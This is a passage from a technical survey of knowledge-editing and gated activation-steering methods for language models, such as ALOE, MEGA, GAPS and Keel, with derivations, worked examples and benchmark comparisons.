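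More edits succeed with ORE than with MEMIT, but ORE protects other facts less well. Yu, Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to constraints that only guide training. The gate contributes little to locality. In a test with 1,000 zsRE edits, removing it lowered locality only from 29.0% to 28.6%, though generalization fell from 92.2% to 85.8%.

The training target also makes subject overfitting likely. The gate learns to open on an edited subject's name, which often comes before the rest of the question, as with ROME's key. REACT's tests use zsRE, a Chinese–English version of zsRE, and CounterFact, so they don't measure subject overfitting.

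### Mechanism-guided steering: choosing where to intervene

REACT shifts every layer and RILKE only one. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, choose the layers by examining models after other editors have changed them. For each attention or MLP component, they measure how much its output $c$ raises the log-probability of an answer $y$:

$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

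They then compare this contribution before and after editing. With ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, most of the added support for the new answer came from attention in the middle and late layers. Attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old answer.

MEGA changes the hidden state just after attention, across a range of layers. For each edit, it collects hidden states from two sets of prompts, one for the old behaviour and one for the new. It reduces them to 512 dimensions and fits a linear map from the first set to the second. MEGA applies the edit only if the prompt lies within a fixed Euclidean distance of it. This gate comes from SAKE, an earlier editor that steers only the last layer.

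Edit success depends heavily on which component is steered. In layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL, steering after attention made 99% of edits succeed, compared with 3% for steering only the MLP outputs. Locality was 87.1% in all four successful layer ranges, which suggests that the gate opens on about 13% of neighbouring prompts and that the steering then changes nearly all of their answers.

Cao and colleagues made 120 separate edits to Llama 2 on each of two datasets. The doubt column shows how often the new answer survived two kinds of prompt that dispute it. The last column comes from RippleEdits and shows how often other facts about the edited subject stayed the same (all figures in per cent):

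| Editor | CounterFact reliability / generalization / locality | Doubt | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 / 81 / 91 | 3 / 41 | 53 |
| In-context editing | 100 / 89 / 34 | 0 / 5 | 86 |
| SAKE | 98 / 83 / 84 | 92 / 96 | 48 |
| MEGA | 99 / 91 / 89 | 100 / 97 | 33 |

MEGA's edits hold up best when a prompt disputes them, but they also do the most damage to other facts about the subject. A prompt that disputes the new answer and a question about a different fact both resemble the edit prompt, so a gate based on distance can easily treat them alike. After an edit to the musician Prince's sibling, for example, the model should still name his mother correctly, but MEGA preserved such facts only a third of the time.

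## ALOE: a learned gate built into the edited layer

RILKE and MEGA apply an edit when a query's hidden state is close enough to a stored one, so they can also apply it to questions that only resemble the edit. ALOE, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, trains a separate address for each edit and builds the addresses into one MLP layer. The reasons for training an address come from *Keys to Robust Edits*, a 2024 paper on the keys that ROME and MEMIT take from the model.

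### Robust Edit Pathway: moving the keys

In ROME, the share of the write that a key $k$ receives is proportional to $\beta(k) = k^\top C^{-1} k_*$, where $k_*$ is the edited key and $C$ the covariance term. *Keys to Robust Edits* derives two conditions on this quantity:

$$\beta(k) \ge \frac{\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2}{a\,\|v_*\|} \;\text{ for rewordings}, \qquad |\beta(k)| \le \frac{\epsilon_3}{b\,\|v_*\|} \;\text{ for unrelated keys}$$

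The three $\epsilon$ terms are gaps between output scores: the old answer's lead before the edit, the lead the new answer needs afterwards, and the lead an unrelated prompt's own answer has over the new one. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model's weights. The size of the write, $\|v_*\|$, is in both denominators, so a larger write reaches more rewordings but also disturbs more unrelated prompts. An edit can meet both conditions only if the keys already separate rewordings from unrelated prompts. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that the edited layer affects the answer through a single attention layer.

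Measurements on Llama 2 suggest that the model's own keys often don't separate text about a subject from unrelated text. For 100 CounterFact subjects, using another name for the subject (such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia") usually cut the key's similarity to the original from 1.0 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Putting 512 tokens of irrelevant text before the prompt left the similarity between 0.2 and 0.9. A search through 80 million tokens of Wikipedia also found unrelated passages with very similar keys. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe".

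In RoSE's tests, different subjects had nearly orthogonal keys on average, whereas this search looked for the worst cases. The paper also reports the two kinds of similarity on different scales, so its figures don't show that the "Kobe" passage was closer to Michael Jordan than another name for Jordan would be.

The paper's remedy, Robust Edit Pathway (REP), adds a small trained network that can move a key before the edited matrix reads it:

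$$\hat k = k + f_{\text{gate}}(k)\, f_{\text{proj}}(k)$$

The projection $f_{\text{proj}}$ moves the keys of the subject's other names towards $k_*$. The gate $f_{\text{gate}}$ works on each token separately and leaves the key unchanged unless its output exceeds 0.9. One term of the training loss rewards whitened similarity to $k_*$, and another keeps $k_*$ itself in place. Neither term includes an unrelated subject, so nothing in the loss directly trains the gate to stay closed.

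The following results are percentages for single CounterFact edits, before and after adding REP. REP's training data did not include the new names for the subject.

| Editor and model | Subject under another name | Reworded prompt | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama 2 | 62.6 → 75.5 | 63.8 → 66.9 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 | 73.4 → 84.4 | 71.9 → 74.2 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| ROME, Qwen2 | 62.7 → 75.6 | 69.4 → 73.1 | 95.6 → 91.0 |
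| MEMIT, Qwen2 | 74.8 → 89.7 | 75.6 → 79.7 | 90.3 → 81.8 |

REP helps much more with new names than with ordinary rewordings, and it noticeably reduces locality on Qwen2. The paper's headline gain of 66.4 points comes from names with scrambled tokens, which the network had seen in training.

### The ALOE layer

ALOE keeps the original matrix $W$ and adds a gated term for each edit:

$$\bar h = \frac{h}{\|h\|}, \qquad g(h) = \phi\big(\alpha \odot (V^\top \bar h - \tau)\big), \qquad F(h) = Wh + U g(h)$$

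Here $h$ is the coefficient vector that $W$ takes as input. Each edit $i$ has an address $v_i$ (a column of $V$), a write $u_i$ (a column of $U$), a threshold $\tau_i$ and a steepness $\alpha_i$. The inner product $v_i \cdot \bar h$ is the edit's score for the current token. The function $\phi$ turns the score into a gate value between 0 and 1, and the layer adds $u_i$, multiplied by that value, to its output.

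An ordinary sigmoid $\sigma$ never quite reaches zero, so every edit would add a trace of its write to every token. ALOE therefore uses a dead-zone sigmoid:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{\max(\sigma(z) - 0.001,\ 0)}{0.999}$$

This is exactly zero whenever $z$ is below about −6.9.

In Llama 3.1 8B, $h$ has 14,336 components and the layer's output has 4,096, so each edit requires storing 14,336 + 4,096 + 2 = 18,434 numbers. The 1,301 edits in the zsRE test add about 24 million parameters, equal to 0.3% of the model's parameters but 41% of those in $W$. At 10,000 edits, the edits would add about three times as many parameters as $W$ has.

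Li and colleagues emphasize that the edited model needs no external retriever or router, but GRACE and HoReN also do their lookup inside a layer. ALOE differs from them mainly in that it trains its addresses, lets gates open partway, and can apply several edits to the same token.

### Training the addresses

ALOE first learns a similarity score from examples. For an edit to someone's birthplace, the positive example is a rewording of the birthplace question. The negatives include unrelated inputs and hard negatives, which are questions about a different relation for the same person, such as their employer. ROME's key doesn't distinguish these same-subject questions from the edit.

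The score between a query $x$ and the edit request $t_i$ uses two learned matrices, $Q$ and $K$, and a positive scale $c$:

$$s(x, t_i) = c\,\big(Q h(x)\big) \cdot k_i, \qquad k_i = \frac{K h(t_i)}{\|K h(t_i)\|}$$

Training pushes the rewording's score above the negatives' scores by a margin and keeps the keys of different edits apart. Each key comes from the whole request, including the subject and relation. When Li and colleagues left out the subject, 632 edits shared only 179 distinct addresses.

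Since $(Qh) \cdot k_i = h \cdot (Q^\top k_i)$, ALOE can fold the two matrices into one starting address per edit, $v_i = c\,Q^\top k_i$, and discard them.

#### Refinement on generated text

The hidden states that a model produces while writing its own answer differ from those for a prepared prompt. ALOE therefore has the model generate continuations, records the hidden states along the way, and adjusts each address to reduce

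$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\, m_i - \min_{h \in P_i} v_i \cdot h + \max_{h \in N_i} v_i \cdot h \,\Big]_+^2$$

where $P_i$ holds the states on which edit $i$ should act, $N_i$ those on which it shouldn't, and $m_i$ is the desired margin. The brackets with the plus sign set negative values to zero. Only the lowest-scoring positive and the highest-scoring negative count, so the loss reaches zero once even these two are far enough apart.

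#### Calibration, with numbers

Calibration then sets $\tau_i$ and $\alpha_i$ so that the lowest-scoring positive state gets a gate of 0.9 and the highest-scoring negative falls into the dead zone. These conditions require $z \approx 2.2$ for the positive and $z \approx -6.9$ for the negative. The gentlest gate that satisfies both has

$$\alpha_i = \frac{9.1}{s^+ - s^-}, \qquad \tau_i = s^+ - \frac{2.2}{\alpha_i}$$

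where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the two scores. Suppose they are 0.80 and 0.50. Then $\alpha_i$ is about 30.4 and $\tau_i$ about 0.728, which gives these gates:

| Query (with invented scores) | Score | $z$ | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original birthplace question | 0.80 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| A rewording outside the calibration data | 0.65 | −2.4 | 0.09 |
| A question about the person's employer | 0.50 | −6.9 | 0 |

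The rewording's score is halfway between those of the other two questions, but it receives only 9% of the write. This is because the gate must be completely closed for the worst negative but only mostly open for the worst positive, which puts the threshold close to the positive's score.

When the positive and negative scores overlap, no threshold can satisfy both conditions. ALOE then uses a gentler gate, starting from a steepness of 8, and searches for the best compromise. At that steepness, the gate closes completely only when the score is 0.86 below the threshold, so such an edit is likely to affect some queries it shouldn't.

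### Fitting the writes together

To find the writes, ALOE first optimizes each edit separately and records how the layer's output needs to change. These changes are the columns of $Y$. With the gate values for positive and negative states in $G^+$ and $G^-$, the starting writes are

$$U_0 = Y G^{+\top}\big(G^+G^{+\top} + \lambda\, G^-G^{-\top} + \mu I\big)^{-1}$$

This minimizes $\|UG^+ - Y\|^2 + \lambda\|UG^-\|^2 + \mu\|U\|^2$, which is MEMIT's least-squares problem with gates in place of keys, plus a penalty on large writes.

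Solving for all the writes at once accounts for overlap between gates. Suppose the prompts for edits A and B each open their own gate to 0.9, and B's prompt also opens A's gate to 0.3. Ignoring the two penalty terms, the solution is $u_A = 1.11\,y_A$ and $u_B = 1.11\,y_B - 0.37\,y_A$. On B's prompt, A's gate lets through $0.3 \times 1.11\,y_A = 0.33\,y_A$, which the $-0.37\,y_A$ term in B's write cancels after B's gate scales it by 0.9. Up to 100 training steps then adjust the writes so that the model generates the right answers, while the gates stay fixed.

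### Results on nine combinations of model and dataset

Li and colleagues tested three models on CounterFact (839 edits), KnowEdit (1,266) and zsRE (1,301), counting an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, ALOE's reliability was between 95.5% and 99.9% and its locality between 98.1% and 100%, but its generalization was only 21.7% to 47.2%.

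None of the other editors was as consistent. On Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, ROME, MEMIT and MEND lost almost all their reliability on CounterFact. GRACE stayed reliable only on Llama 2 and, as in earlier tests, missed nearly all rewordings. The table shows some of the individual results, with reliability as a range over the three datasets and the other cells giving generalization, then locality (all in per cent):

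| Model | Editor | Reliability | CounterFact | KnowEdit | zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 82.1–97.7 | 12.9 / 83.8 | 80.1 / 100 | 89.1 / 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | ALOE | 95.5 or more | 28.9 / 98.2 | 47.2 / 100 | 46.4 / 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.2–99.6 | 81.3 / 32.5 | 79.8 / 57.8 | 90.1 / 52.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | ROME | 97.9–98.6 | 57.1 / 20 or less | 62.5 / 20 or less | 89.8 / 20 or less |
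| Qwen3 8B | GRACE | 34.3–41.4 | 0.1 / 97.1 | 0.8 / 100 | 1.1 / 100 |

On Llama 2, AlphaEdit is clearly better than ALOE on KnowEdit and zsRE, with the same locality and much higher generalization. ALOE does better on the newer models, where AlphaEdit and ROME change far more of what they should leave alone.

The comparison probably favours ALOE in one respect, because ALOE calibrates its gates and fits its writes with the whole set of edits available. Li and colleagues describe no way to add an edit later. MEMIT's reliability on Llama 2 was at most 16.2%, far below its original results with batch editing, most likely because the other editors made their edits one after another in this comparison.

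It is also unclear which dataset "CounterFact" is. The edit counts match those in the comparison of SCR with ten editors, which used WikiData-counterfact. If ALOE was tested on that dataset too, the locality questions included other facts about the edited subject, and a score of 98% would be more impressive than the same score on CounterFact, whose locality questions are about neighbouring subjects.

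HoReN's 93% generalization on zsRE with Llama 3.1 is about twice ALOE's best score. Fang and colleagues counted matching tokens instead of exact answers, but this probably explains little of the gap, because AlphaEdit's generalization was nearly the same in both tests (92% and 90%). The stricter scoring matters more for locality, where AlphaEdit scored 74% in HoReN's test and 53% in ALOE's.

### Good rankings and closed gates

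Li and colleagues also tested the addresses without any writes, on 632 CounterFact examples whose subjects were not in the training data. They compared each query with its own edit and with 16 requests about the same subject but a different relation. Scope AUC is the chance that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure | Learned addresses | Raw hidden states |
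|---|---|---|
| Scope AUC | 0.998 | 0.637 |
| Matching pairs above the threshold | 99.1% | 18.0% |
| Correct edit ranked first among the same-subject requests | 85.8% | 31.2% |

The learned addresses wrongly accepted 4.2% of non-matching pairs. Training on other models with the same settings gave nearly the same AUC. Raw hidden states did poorly here but worked for HoReN on zsRE, where the unrelated questions are easier to reject.

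The gates in the finished model rarely open for reworded requests, even though these addresses look excellent. With 839 edits in Llama 3.1, the average gate value was 0.860 for original requests and 0.057 for reworded ones.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be perfect even if the gate stays mostly closed for every rewording. In the worked example, the rewording scores above the negative, so the ranking is perfect, but the gate opens to only 0.09 for the rewording.

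That can't be the whole explanation, since 99.1% of matching pairs also passed the threshold in the test. The addresses must have changed between the test and the finished model, or the rewordings must have been harder. Refinement is a likely cause. Li and colleagues describe the generated text as continuations of the original requests. If the positive states include no rewordings, refinement can separate them from the negatives by details of the exact wording, which an address with 14,336 components is large enough to encode. Calibration would then place the threshold just below the original request's score.

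The gate averages are also hard to reconcile with the generalization scores. ALOE gave the new answer to at least 21.7% of rewordings in every combination. With an overall average gate of 0.057, the successful rewordings could have averaged at most about 0.26, even if the gate was fully closed for all the others. Either a partly open gate is often enough to produce the new answer, or the edit also acts at tokens that this measurement left out.

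### Address failures and write failures

ALOE's gates show whether an error comes from the address or the write. The address has failed if the gate stays closed on a rewording, and the write has failed if the gate opens but the model still gives the wrong answer. With ROME or MEMIT, the two errors can't be told apart from the model's output.

Most of ALOE's missed rewordings are address failures. To see what each stage of construction contributes, Li and colleagues removed one at a time in a test with 256 CounterFact edits:

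- Without refinement on generated text, reliability fell by 55.0 points.
- Without calibration, reliability fell by 24.8 points and locality by 96.5, while generalization rose slightly.
- Without the term that keeps writes small on negative states, no score changed by more than half a point.

Calibration therefore accounts for nearly all of ALOE's locality, whereas ORE's gate contributed little to ORE's. Presumably the uncalibrated gates stay partly open for every query, so every query receives a mixture of all 256 writes. The calibrated gates still occasionally open when they shouldn't. After 839 edits, the hidden states of unrelated prompts had changed by 11.5% on average, but the median change was zero, so a minority of prompts accounted for all of the change.

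A wider gate would be less risky if the write adapted to the query. For each edit, ALOE always adds the same vector $u_i$ and can only scale it. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) presents SoftEdit, which instead stores a small change $\Delta W_e$ to the model's last weight matrix and applies it when a query is close to the stored one. The resulting change, $\Delta W_e h$, depends on the query's hidden state $h$. SoftEdit is meant for questions with several plausible answers, such as possible diagnoses, where a small difference between two cases can shift the probabilities. "Calibration" here means matching those probabilities to the answers people gave, and is unrelated to ALOE's thresholds.

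### ScopeEdit: a gate on what enters the weights

For models that read images as well as text, an edit should also carry over to other pictures of the same thing. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first examined edits that an earlier editor, M-ORE, had made successfully to one such model, LLaVA-v1.5. Of these edits, 62.2% worked correctly beyond the original request, 28.6% failed to carry over to reworded questions or altered images, 7.2% changed unrelated answers, and 2.0% had both problems.

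Their editor, ScopeEdit, divides each weight change into a local part, which it always writes in full, and a shared part, which is meant to carry the edit across images and text. A gate scales the shared part:

$$\gamma = \sigma\big(\beta(\cos(z_t, z_v) - \tau)\big)\cdot\frac{\min(\|z_t\|, \|z_v\|)}{\max(\|z_t\|, \|z_v\|)}$$

The vectors $z_t$ and $z_v$ are projections of the layer's keys for the text and the image. The first factor is large when they point in similar directions, and the second when they have similar lengths. With invented settings of $\beta = 10$ and $\tau = 0.5$:

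| Cosine | Lengths | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 and 5 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 4 and 5 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 1 and 5 | 0.19 |

ScopeEdit computes this gate once, when it writes the edit. Afterwards the change is part of the weights and affects every query, as with MEMIT, so the gate can limit how strongly an edit spreads but can't block the edit for a particular query.

The gate's measured effect is small. After 100 edits to LLaVA on an image-captioning task, removing the gate raised generalization to altered images from 86.5% to 89.8%. It also lowered locality from 98.2% to 95.0% on text and from 91.6% to 89.8% on images. The locality score compares each model only with the one just before it, so it could miss gradual drift, but a plot of hidden states after 100 edits showed no obvious drift.

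The split into two parts matters more. With a single part, generalization to altered images fell to 78.4%, about the same as M-ORE's 78.3%. But on VLKEB, a benchmark of more realistic edits, ScopeEdit's lead over M-ORE on LLaVA nearly disappeared. After 100 edits, ScopeEdit averaged 78.2% and M-ORE 77.9%, and both had an image locality of only about 51%.

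## Gates for behaviours: conditional steering and add-on modules

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states to change how it writes, such as its tone, language or toxicity. REACT shifts hidden states in a similar way to change single facts. A factual edit comes with a prompt and a new answer, but a behavioural edit has neither, because toxic language, for example, can appear in an answer to almost any prompt. The operator therefore has to provide examples of the texts the change is meant for, and a gate has to recognize such texts.

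### Steering vectors and condition vectors

A steering vector comes from two sets of example texts. The target texts show the behaviour the operator wants, and the source texts show the behaviour to avoid. The vector $v$ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets:

$$v = \mu^{\text{tar}} - \mu^{\text{src}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Plain activation steering needs no training, but it adds the same vector at every token the model writes, whatever the text is about. This can make the writing less fluent and the answers less accurate.

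Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a gate. A condition vector $c$ represents the kind of context in which the steering should apply, and CAST adds $v$ only if the hidden state is closely enough aligned with it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, g(h)\, v, \qquad g(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{align}(h, c) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

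An operator could pair a condition vector for legal questions with a steering vector for formal language, so the hidden states would stay unchanged for a question about cooking. A later method, DSAS, replaces the yes-or-no gate with the output of a small classifier, so the steering gets stronger as the unwanted behaviour becomes more evident.

### GAPS: a separate decision for each dimension

Once its gate opens, CAST changes every component of the hidden state. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) argue that this is unnecessary because many components carry no information about the behaviour and others may already have a harmless value. GAPS therefore adds two gates for each component $d$.

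The separability gate is fixed in advance. It estimates $\mathrm{AUROC}_d$, the chance that the component is larger for a random source text than for a random target text. A value of 0.5 means that the component can't tell them apart. GAPS keeps the component only if the estimate is far enough from 0.5:

$$m^{\text{sep}}_d = \mathbb{1}\{|\mathrm{AUROC}_d - \tfrac12| > 7\sigma_0\}, \qquad \sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{src}} + N_{\text{tar}} + 1}{12\,N_{\text{src}}N_{\text{tar}}}}$$

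Here $\sigma_0$ is the variation produced by chance. With 700 texts of each kind, it is about 0.015, so GAPS keeps components whose AUROC is below 0.39 or above 0.61.

The posterior gate runs at every token. It models the component's values as one normal distribution for source texts and another for target texts, and opens only if the current value is more likely under the source distribution:

$$m^{\text{post}}_d(h) = \mathbb{1}\{\mathcal{N}(h_d;\, \mu^{\text{src}}_d, \sigma^{\text{src}}_d) > \mathcal{N}(h_d;\, \mu^{\text{tar}}_d, \sigma^{\text{tar}}_d)\}$$

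The full update is $h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, g(h)\,(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)) \odot v$, where $g$ is the gate from CAST or DSAS. With invented numbers, a strength of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 throughout, three components would change like this after CAST's gate has opened:

| Component | Toxic average | Non-toxic average | Current value | After CAST | After CAST with GAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
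| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

Component 2 has an AUROC of about 0.47, so the separability gate excludes it. Component 3 carries information about toxicity, but its current value is closer to the non-toxic average, so the posterior gate does not change it.

The posterior gate can also open in the wrong place if the two distributions have different widths. Suppose component 1 had a standard deviation of 3 in toxic text and 1 in non-toxic text. A value of −4 would then be more likely under the toxic distribution, only because it is wider. GAPS would subtract 2 and move the value to −6, further from both averages.

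### Measuring selectivity when there is no right answer

The usual locality score doesn't work well for free text, because a model that samples its words rarely writes the same text twice, even without an edit. Papers on steering instead vary the steering strength and measure how much general ability the model loses as its behaviour changes. One method counts as more selective than another if it changes the behaviour more for the same loss of ability.

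Fereidouni and colleagues measured the loss by perplexity on Wikipedia sentences and by the average probability of the correct answer on MMLU. They used two tasks. For toxicity, the models continued prompts that tend to draw toxic text, ten times each, and a classifier labelled the results. For concept removal, the models had to avoid one of seven concepts, such as babies or churches. The concept scores are percentages of the unsteered model's score:

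| Method | Gemma 3 4B, toxic texts (%) | MMLU probability | Perplexity | Gemma 3 4B, concept score | Qwen3 1.7B, toxic texts (%) | Qwen3 1.7B, concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.5 | 0.586 | 16.1 | 100 | 6.4 | 100 |
| CAST | 3.7 | 0.570 | 15.9 | 64.7 | 3.6 | 66.8 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.1 | 0.569 | 15.7 | 49.5 | 2.1 | 61.4 |

The MMLU and perplexity columns are for Gemma on the toxicity task. Adding GAPS to DSAS gave the largest improvement, lowering Gemma's share of toxic texts from 3.5% to 0.5%. Most of the gain came from the posterior gate. On Gemma's concept task, the posterior gate alone did better than both gates together (46.4), and the separability gate alone did worse than plain CAST (69.9).

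Steering slightly improved Gemma's perplexity but lowered its MMLU score, so the two measures of loss don't always match. Neither shows how often a gate opened on a harmless prompt. If steering made the answer to a harmless question blander without making it wrong or ungrammatical, both scores would hardly change.

### Contextual gates for several behaviours at once

Steering two behaviours together is harder than steering each one alone, because their vectors can overlap. If two steering directions of length 1 have an inner product of 0.5, adding 4 units of each moves the hidden state 6 units along both. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, address this by letting the strength depend on the hidden state. For each behaviour $a$ and layer $\ell$ they keep the steering direction $d$ fixed and train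 a small gate:

$$\alpha^{(a)}_\ell = w^{(a)\top}_\ell h_\ell + b^{(a)}_\ell, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \sum_a \alpha^{(a)}_\ell\, d^{(a)}_\ell$$

A gate of this kind can stop pushing once the text already shows the behaviour. For example, a gate for formal language with the invented values $w = -0.5\,d$ and $b = 2$ gives a push of 2 to a hidden state with no component along $d$. If the component is 4, the push is zero, and if it is 6, the gate pulls the hidden state back by 1. Constant steering would add the same amount in all three cases.

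Gurgurov and colleagues train the gates to make the steered model better at predicting example texts that show the desired behaviour. A penalty keeps each gate's output near the best constant strength, since the gates otherwise tend to shut down. They first train each gate alone, then all of them together with every behaviour switched on, so that each gate can adjust to what the others add.

They tested nine models on 126 combinations of a language and a behaviour, such as Arabic with a formal style. The score is the harmonic mean of how well the answer fits the language, how well it shows the behaviour and, where needed, whether it still answers the question:

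| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained after the first | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

Here too, selectivity is measured by how much the model's other abilities decline. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with two jointly trained gates and 41.6% with two constant steering strengths. The paper also compares the steered model with one instructed to show the behaviour, assuming that following an instruction is a natural way for the model to change. The divergence between their predictions in the last five layers was 6.0 with jointly trained gates and 9.0 with constant steering, so gated steering was closer to the effect of an instruction.

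These gates adjust how strongly to steer, but they are not trained to turn steering off for unrelated prompts. A linear formula almost never outputs exactly zero, the penalty discourages small values, and the training texts all show the desired behaviour. Steering on every prompt is reasonable if a user wants every answer in formal Arabic, but an operator who wanted the change only in certain contexts would still need a condition like CAST's.

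### Modules that stay off until triggered

*Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes small add-on networks that an AI agent writes and attaches to a frozen model. Each module computes one specific thing, such as the product of two numbers, and stays off until it is needed. Until a module fires, the model's output is bit-for-bit identical to the original model's. SERAC gives the same guarantee for prompts that its classifier rejects.

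The agent, Claude Code, built the modules in a loop:

1. Run the model on a set of tasks.
2. Read its failures.
3. Pick failures that follow a pattern a small program could fix.
4. Write that program directly as weights.
5. Attach it to the model, and keep it if the scores go up.

Most of the modules are exact programs, including a calculator, logic solvers and rules for following instructions. A module for reading images has a small trained part. Some modules write a result directly into the model's hidden states without adding text. One of them detects mistakes and makes the model redo its reasoning, which raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52% to 56%. The calculator raised accuracy on multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100%.

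Several modules can work together. These are the gains, in per cent, from attaching them without further training of the model. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 13 | 35 |
| IFEval | Qwen3-0.6B, with 14 modules | 58 | 72 |
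| BIG-Bench Hard | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 41 | 55 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B after reinforcement learning, with 8 modules | 68 | 83 |

The model can also learn when to use its modules. With reinforcement learning on GSM8K, it reached 80% with modules attached and 68% without, and it learned to switch off modules that were broken or useless. These gains call for some caution because the agent looks for weaknesses on a benchmark and keeps whatever raises its score. The models are also very small, and a larger model has fewer gaps that a simple program could fill. The same modules helped the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 after the agent refitted their connections, but they helped the 4-billion-parameter version only a little.

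The topic blocker is the clearest example of a gate on behaviour. It makes the model refuse requests about mathematics and catches about 99% of them. That rate corresponds to reliability and generalization. Judging the blocker also requires the share of other requests it refuses by mistake, which the post's list of headline results doesn't include. Even a small share could matter. If 1% of 10,000 requests were about mathematics and the blocker wrongly refused 5% of the rest, it would refuse 99 mathematics requests and 495 others, so five out of six refusals would be mistakes.

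### Direct edits to shared weights

An agent can also change the model's own weights. Such an edit has no gate, so it is active for every prompt, and testing is the only protection against side effects.

The best-known example comes from Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab at MIT, who call the approach weight-space programming. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, some practice questions and 50 requests to run the model. After 158 turns and about 20 hours, Astra found an edit that raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit changed 131,072 of the model's 0.8 billion weights, or 0.016%.

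The edit did not teach the model mathematics. The original model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens on 93.0% of the problems, and the edit lowered this to 33.1% by removing a direction associated with repetition. With a unit vector $u$ for that direction, an edit of this kind changes a weight matrix and its output as follows:

$$W' = W - \alpha\, uu^\top W, \qquad \Delta h = -\alpha\, u\,(u^\top W a)$$

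This is a rank-one change like ROME's. It reduces the component of the layer's output along $u$ by the fraction $\alpha$, so it has no effect when that component is zero. The edit is therefore somewhat selective even without a gate, as long as the model uses that direction only for repetition.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an agent might find such an edit by trying many candidates instead of understanding the model. An edit found this way is only known to work on the kind of question used to test the candidates. The lack of understanding may not matter to someone who only wants a better model.

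#### Keel: paired tests on held-out questions

In *Keel*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) use the same agent to repair two small models that read images, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B. These models also get stuck in loops. On practice questions, the smaller one ran out of tokens 46.9% of the time, and most of those answers ended in repeated text.

Keel checks each edit with a paired test, in which the original and edited models answer the same questions with the same random seeds. If $g^0_{ij}$ and $g^1_{ij}$ are 1 when the $j$-th of $n$ answers to question $i$ is correct before and after the edit, the estimated gain over $m$ questions and its standard error are

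$$d_i = \frac1n\sum_j (g^1_{ij} - g^0_{ij}), \qquad \hat\delta = \frac1m\sum_i d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \hat\delta)^2}{m(m-1)}}$$

A test with one answer to each of 256 questions is too small to reliably detect a gain of a few points. An edit that fixes 38 answers and breaks 28 gains 3.9 points, but the standard error is 3.2 points. A reduction in loops is far easier to detect, since a successful edit can remove most of them. Keel therefore asks the agent to reduce the number of answers that run out of tokens without significantly lowering accuracy. Several agents work independently, and the final choice depends on 1,000 questions that none of them has seen. An edit passes if the share of cut-off answers falls by more than two standard errors and accuracy rises at all. Without this objective and a diagnosis of the failures, four of five agents submitted no edit.

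The edit chosen for the smaller model halves a loop direction in the outputs of 15 attention blocks. The agent also ran controls that make blind search a less likely explanation. Fully removing the direction from attention outputs lowered the share of loops by 31 percentage points, amplifying it raised the share by 19 points, and a random direction of the same size had little effect.

Across six image benchmarks, the edit reduced loops from 26.1% to 4.3% of answers and raised average accuracy from 48.2% to 51.9%. For the larger model, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 70.4%. The improvement carried over to finding buttons on a screen, a task the practice questions didn't include. These benchmarks don't measure how the edits affected text-only tasks.

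Fan and colleagues also count the answers that got worse, which an average hides:

| Model | Correct before | Still correct | No longer correct | Newly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 3,544 | 2,994 | 550 | 810 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4,679 | 4,250 | 429 | 806 |

The smaller model lost 16% of its correct answers and the larger one 9%. Some of this is due to chance, because the same model can give different answers when run twice. Without comparing two runs of the original model, we can't tell how much of the loss the edits caused.

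The MIT edit, which Astra found using only text, did better than this on the same image benchmarks, averaging 55.0% for the smaller model. Adding a further Keel edit gave 56.1%, but the difference could be due to chance.

#### A model that edits its own weights

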